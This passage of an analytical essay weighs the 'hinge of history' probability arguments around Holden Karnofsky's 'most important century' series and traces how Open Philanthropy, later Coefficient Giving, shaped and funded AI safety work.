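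Mogensen proposes that the hinge claim should require only that the expected number of future people be enormous. The prior is then the average of 1/N, where N is the number of people still to come in millions, rather than 1 divided by the average of N. Small values of N dominate the average of 1/N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone adds 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the chance of being among the million most influential people. This is 13 orders of magnitude above MacAskill's figure. The correction helps Karnofsky's weaker sense of "most important" more than his stronger one, because only the weaker sense is compatible with the end of civilization.

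In 2024, the essayist Freddie deBoer brought a cruder version of the base-rate argument to a wider audience in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. He assumed that humanity will last 300,000 years in all and asked why a single 100-year life should overlap with humanity's most important period. He said such a life covers .33% of the total, but the correct figure is 0.033%.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, the blogger Scott Alexander answered that calendar years are the right unit for asteroid strikes but not for inventions. About 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now, and he roughly estimated that 15% of all technological and economic progress, in proportional terms, has taken place within deBoer's lifetime. There have been two changes on the scale he was considering, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he put the chance of another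 within a lifetime at about 30%. Two events are a very small sample, and the estimate assumes that progress continues at a similar pace. It is also the chance of another great revolution, not of the most important one ever, so it supports Karnofsky's forecast of transformative AI more than the title of his series.

### The remaining gap

Karnofsky acknowledged that 1 in 1,000 was still about 100 times too low for his purposes and that he therefore had a burden of proof to meet. He did not work out the Bayes factor this would take, but it follows from his figures:

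- from 1 in 1,000 to 15%: (15/85) ÷ (1/999) ≈ 180
- from 1 in 1,000 to 30%: (30/70) ÷ (1/999) ≈ 430

Both are above the conventional threshold for decisive evidence, though far below the 10 million in MacAskill's example.

Part of the gap might close before anyone examines AI in detail. Open Philanthropy's report on "semi-informative priors" describes a hypothetical person who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year this person learns only how long people have been trying to build artificial general intelligence, how much they have invested, and that they have not yet succeeded. The method extends the old puzzle of how confident to be that the sun will rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen every day so far. Because the effort is young and growing fast, the coming decades will contain a large share of all the work ever done on the problem, so success in that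 time is more likely than it would be after thousands of years of failure. The report's best guesses are an 8% chance of success by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% (range 5–35%) by 2100.

Karnofsky described these figures as lower than his own, but not much lower. He didn't put them through his chain of reasoning, which gives at least a 1/2 chance to each of two further steps, but the result is easy to work out:

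- weaker sense: 20% × 1/2 = 10%
- stronger sense: 20% × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5%

Raising these to the 33% and 17% he reaches with his own forecast takes a Bayes factor of only about 4, slightly more than MacAskill allows for a single modest trial, so this calculation leaves almost no burden of proof.

But it disappears only because the calculation already includes the two factors of one half. These are Karnofsky's judgments, not base rates, and they concern the claim MacAskill doubts, that one invention will settle the rest of history. Someone who gave each step a 1 in 10 chance would get 20% × 1/10 × 1/10, or 0.2%, which is within MacAskill's range. The semi-informative priors are therefore a reply to the complaint that AI this century is too wild to take seriously, but they don't help resolve the dispute about its consequences.

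Karnofsky also responded to the suspicion that people always think their own time is special. A review of past AI forecasts had found one period of excessive optimism, from 1956 to 1973, rather than the repeated false alarms that skeptics often describe. He added that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and that we should distrust any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. However, a rule that is wrong about one century in a million is still very accurate, so this objection depends on how much that one mistake would matter. If it means losing the chance to influence billions of years, it could matter enough to justify acting on a small probability. MacAskill himself wrote in 2019 that even a 0.1% chance of being at the hinge might justify spending significant resources on whatever would be best if it were true.

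### Whether money does more good now or later

MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on the prior, is that growing knowledge has made each generation better at doing good. If knowledge keeps growing, he expects that the most influential people are not yet born. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice, and saw slavery as part of the natural order. MacAskill argues that we should prefer that such a person had passed their money on to us instead of trying to improve the long-run future directly. Even in 1970, scientists had not yet developed the idea of nuclear winter, and philosophers had barely begun to study the ethics of creating people.

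Mogensen finds this surprising, because earlier people can affect later ones but not the other way round. The argument works only if much of the influence that past people had on us counts as investment, and MacAskill's line between investment and direct spending is hard to follow. He counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but apparently counts spreading lasting values through a religion as direct spending. Mogensen also argues that MacAskill compares the wrong things, because a donor has to choose between spending and investing today. If the value of both has risen together over the centuries, the rise in the value of direct spending is no reason to wait.

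Shlegeris objected that the base-rate argument should count against investing too, since money invested this early in history would have an extraordinary effect. MacAskill answered that a patient donor need only believe that investing now does more good than spending now, not that this is the best time ever to invest. The reply is convincing because the first belief is a much weaker claim than the second.

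Karnofsky's case doesn't settle the donor's question, because it addresses how much could be decided this century, not how much good a dollar can do in it. If a century decided everything but nobody in it knew how to improve the outcome, it would not be especially influential by MacAskill's definition. MacAskill also considers a narrower claim that compares us only with people in the next 1,000 years, to whom a donor might realistically pass money. He still sees little reason to favor the present over the next few centuries. Karnofsky's best answer is that there may be a deadline, since human donors may have little left to influence once people are no longer the main force in events. But that answer relies on his AI forecasts, and he never compares the value of spending in 2021 with that of spending in, say, 2071.

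### MacAskill's later position

MacAskill has since moved a long way toward Karnofsky's position. In a 2025 interview, the career-advice group 80,000 Hours asked him about his earlier skepticism, under the heading "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". He said he had been informally comparing the "outside view", which assumes that our time is ordinary and that broad trends will continue, with the "inside view", which looks at the mechanisms behind the trends. He thought the inside view had done better at predicting the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He acknowledged that superforecasters did not share many of his new views.

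He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy into quite a large one. That can happen only once, and he expected the surge of investment to produce more progress toward human-level AI than in any other decade. He now took seriously the possibility of such AI within three to five years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, argue that AI that can speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into about a decade. They expect this to bring new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and a scramble for resources in space. They also argue that people cannot always leave such problems for future AI to solve.

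In the interview, MacAskill gave no new probability for the hinge claim and did not withdraw his argument that later people will know more. But he has changed his mind about the evidence and the timing, and that weakens his old case for waiting. A 5% annual return multiplies money 17,000-fold over 200 years but adds only about 63% over ten. If the decisive period comes within a decade, a donor who waits gains little from investment growth and has to rely on knowing much more by then about how to spend the money.

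## The series and Open Philanthropy

For years before Karnofsky wrote the series, Open Philanthropy had been weighing whether to spend its money or wait. Most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the organization would lean toward holding money in reserve while it worked out its priorities, though it tentatively expected to give large sums to longtermist causes later. The belief that transformative AI had a real chance of arriving by 2036 was already helping to shape those priorities.

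### The belief came before the research

Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) traces Open Philanthropy's AI work back to 2015. In 2016, Open Philanthropy estimated that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. That year it also gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, despite strong reservations about the institute's research agenda, and it later gave the institute another $3.75 million over three years.

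In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a much larger grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. In 2018, Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. All of these decisions predate the series, which Karnofsky published in 2021.

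Open Philanthropy set up its Worldview Investigations team in 2019 to examine debatable beliefs that it was already acting on. Staff would study the arguments on both sides and write them up so that outsiders could criticize them. The team modeled this work on GiveWell's public write-ups on charities that distribute bednets. A thoughtful person who did not trust the staff should be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or point out the mistake. The team knew that most people would never try, but thought the possibility would keep its own thinking healthier. Joe Carlsmith joined the team in 2019 and eventually led it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls an early summary of the hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

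Karnofsky built much of the series from the team's work. On timing, he used Cotra's biological anchors, Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power and Davidson's semi-informative priors. On economic growth, he relied on Davidson's study of explosive growth and Roodman's model of economic history. Cotra also contributed a guest post on why modern AI might be hard to align with human intentions. Davidson's main report on how quickly AI might go from automating some mental work to automating all of it appeared only in 2023.

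In the 2021 interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky said he wrote the series because "we're making really big decisions based on this strong belief". The reasoning had existed only in conversations, on whiteboards and in "Google Docs floating around", where skeptics couldn't examine it, and he thought it unhealthy to rely so heavily on it. The team's reports partly solved this problem, but they were long and technical, and nobody had explained how they fitted together.

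So Open Philanthropy influenced the series before the series could influence it. This affects how strong the research is as evidence. Cotra's much more elaborate method gave about the same chance of transformative AI by 2036 as the organization's 2016 estimate. The earlier estimate may have been a good one. But Cotra worked for the organization that had made it, and many of her inputs were judgments, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than the same result from an unconnected group would have been.

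On his summary page, *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky disclosed that he had co-founded Open Philanthropy and credited its researchers by name. He also thanked his wife, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, for commenting on drafts. He later wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had expected readers of one of his posts to assume she owned significant equity in Anthropic, and that he had edited the post to say so and to mention her equity in OpenAI.

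### What changed after 2021

The series' effect on research questions is the easiest to document. In early 2022 Karnofsky published *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, an agenda that starts from the series' thesis, and said he hoped to explore Open Philanthropy funding or prizes for people who worked on it. That February, a notice in 80,000 Hours' *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline* directed readers to the agenda. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, his co-CEO since June 2021, listed Karnofsky's questions on AI alignment among Open Philanthropy's new worldview research.

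Staff could also recommend the series to newcomers. George Rosenfeld, now deputy director for the organization's work on global catastrophic risks, wrote to friends and family in April 2026 that the present might turn out to be "one of the most important turning points in human history". His letter, *A personal letter on transformative AI* (Rosenfeld 2026), recommended Karnofsky's series for further reading, but he did not say that it had persuaded him. He had long been skeptical, and changed his mind as AI kept exceeding his cautious predictions.

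The series plausibly influenced Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. Open Philanthropy launched the contest in March 2023 to find considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) listed prizes of $25,000 to $75,000. Karnofsky had raised the idea of prizes a year before the contest and had said he wrote the series partly to attract criticism. However, the worldview team had wanted the same criticism since 2019, so Open Philanthropy might well have held the contest without him.

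A large effect would matter most on Open Philanthropy's spending, but the evidence there shows little more than the order of events. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fits a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 and finds growth of about $9 million a year in 2020 dollars, although the totals vary a good deal around the line. If the series had greatly increased spending, the increase should appear in the following years. An outside analysis reproduced on Longterm Wiki counts $62 million in grants for technical AI safety in 2022 and only $43 million in 2023, excluding grants for testing what AI models can do.

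The sharp rise came later. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives broader totals, covering technical safety, security and building up the field:

| Year | AI safety commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) |

If the earlier linear trend had continued, the 2025 figure would have been $105 million. The actual figure was more than three times as high. Inflation can't explain a gap that large, though the two data series may not count exactly the same grants.

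The organization's overall plans are just as hard to attribute to Karnofsky's argument. In its review of 2021, it announced that it would roughly double its giving in 2022, from about $400 million, and triple it by 2025. Berger writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the tentative plan for 2022 included $500 million for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, up from $300 million the year before. About half of the planned increase for 2022 was therefore for global health, so the growth isn't clear evidence of a belief that time was short. Through 2022, roughly 70% of the organization's total funding went to its global health and wellbeing portfolio and 30% to its longtermist one.

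Longtermist spending grew in 2022. Berger attributed this to the field having matured enough to use more money, as one would expect after years of grants. Then a fall in the stock market cut the available assets by almost half, and total giving for the year came to just over $650 million. The series may have affected these figures, but nobody could separate its effect from those of the market, the supply of good projects and, from the end of 2022, the public's discovery of ChatGPT.

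Berger's account is evidence against the series having had a large effect on the organization's leadership. He was one of the "beta readers" who gave Karnofsky substantial comments on drafts, so he knew the argument well. Yet in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that he had at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He had also begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and he changed his mind because it kept going.

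### What the organization now says

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that AI was very promising but might bring unprecedented dangers, and that there was only "a narrow window" to put safeguards in place. Its tone has since become more urgent. Coefficient Giving (2026) told job applicants that it would consider itself responsible if nobody provided funding that could prevent a global catastrophe from transformative AI or biotechnology.

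The pace of giving has increased abruptly. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organizations that could absorb more money later. In August alone the organization committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025 before adjusting for inflation. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, 12 days after the first conversation.

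Coefficient Giving attributes this haste to rapid progress in AI, the spread of AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies, and the chance that new donors will soon arrive with a great deal of money. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so it thinks a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. This reverses the 2018 decision to err on the side of waiting. It fits Karnofsky's view that the important period may be close, though the reasons are based on developments since he wrote.

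The organization also has not adopted his thesis as an official position. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* lists the series as something Karnofsky wrote outside his work there and states that there is no "institutional view" on AI. This is in some tension with his 2021 statement that the premise was driving many of the longtermist team's decisions. Staff can disagree about AI timelines and risks and still rely on a common premise when they divide up a budget, and a critic would want to see that premise defended. Berger describes the current strategy as spreading bets across many possible futures, with a separate team led by Claire Zabel planning for the possibility that transformative AI is only a few years away.

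### Karnofsky's later work

Karnofsky's career followed his argument more closely than Open Philanthropy's budget did. He ended the series with a "Call to Vigilance" instead of a call to action because he thought many of the obvious actions might make matters worse. Over the next two years he tried to be more specific. In 2022 he considered how a company might align transformative AI if it expected to build it within a year. He also described three hopes for alignment: reading an AI's aims directly from its "digital brain", limiting what it can do, and using some AI systems to supervise others. In 2023 he wrote about how the world could stumble into catastrophe, and what AI companies, governments and individuals could do to help.

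On 8 March 2023 Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy to work directly on AI safety, starting with standards that might keep companies from deploying dangerous systems. The series was probably not the only cause, since he, Berger and the main donors had been discussing since 2018 how the organization would run without him. He left for good in April 2024 and became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Cold Takes' *About (+highlights)* still lists that position, but in January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where he has worked on its safety policies and its preparations for highly advanced AI.

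### Can a field test the beliefs of its main funder?

A funder that believes AI will soon transform the world will tend to support people who believe it too. If the field is small, those people become its experts, and their agreement then looks like evidence for the belief. Coefficient Giving's account of its success shows how this could happen. It says it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety. In 2019 it made a first grant of $250,000 to what became MATS, a training program that began with five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The effect can occur even if they are all sincere, because people who think the subject is overblown seldom apply.

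Funding can also make a project more respectable. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that $30 million was too little to matter much to OpenAI, so its main benefit must have been approval from a funder known for its concern about safety. He called the arrangement "mutual validation". Open Philanthropy had itself listed greater legitimacy for safety work as an expected benefit of such partnerships, so the disagreement is mainly about which side was gaining legitimacy from the other.

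Karnofsky had close personal ties to two people who influenced the series. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. In the acknowledgements to the series, Karnofsky named both men, along with Carl Shulman, as the most immediate source of a huge amount of his thinking. Because the ties were disclosed, readers can take them into account, but they still need an independent opinion of his case.

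Open Philanthropy did fund disagreement, which is the best reply to the charge. Davidson's report on explosive growth links to reviews by economists, including his exchanges with the skeptical ones. The top prize in the Worldviews Contest went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that, according to Berger and Oehlsen, strongly challenged Open Philanthropy's thinking. They also point to two studies, both by groups Open Philanthropy had funded, that reached opposing conclusions about whether AI language models help people make biological weapons. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which they don't mention, is an even better example. Open Philanthropy was supporting it before and after MacAskill and Mogensen published their papers on the hinge of history in the institute's working paper series, and those papers are the most serious philosophical challenge to Karnofsky's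 title.

These examples show that critics could get money and a hearing, but not that criticism ever changed a large grant. In a contest about timelines and risk, the funder still chooses the questions and the winners. The funder's influence is less of a concern for forecasts of AI capabilities, because events test them no matter who paid for them, and most recent errors have underestimated progress. Nothing comparable has tested the claim about value lock-in, so it depends much more on the opinions of a small, connected group.

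The team meant to make such beliefs checkable has meanwhile shrunk. Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith all left in 2025, Carlsmith for Anthropic. Berger sees it as a good sign that other organizations can now host this kind of research, some of it with Coefficient Giving's support. He has said he may rebuild an AI research team, mainly to turn outside research into plans for grants.
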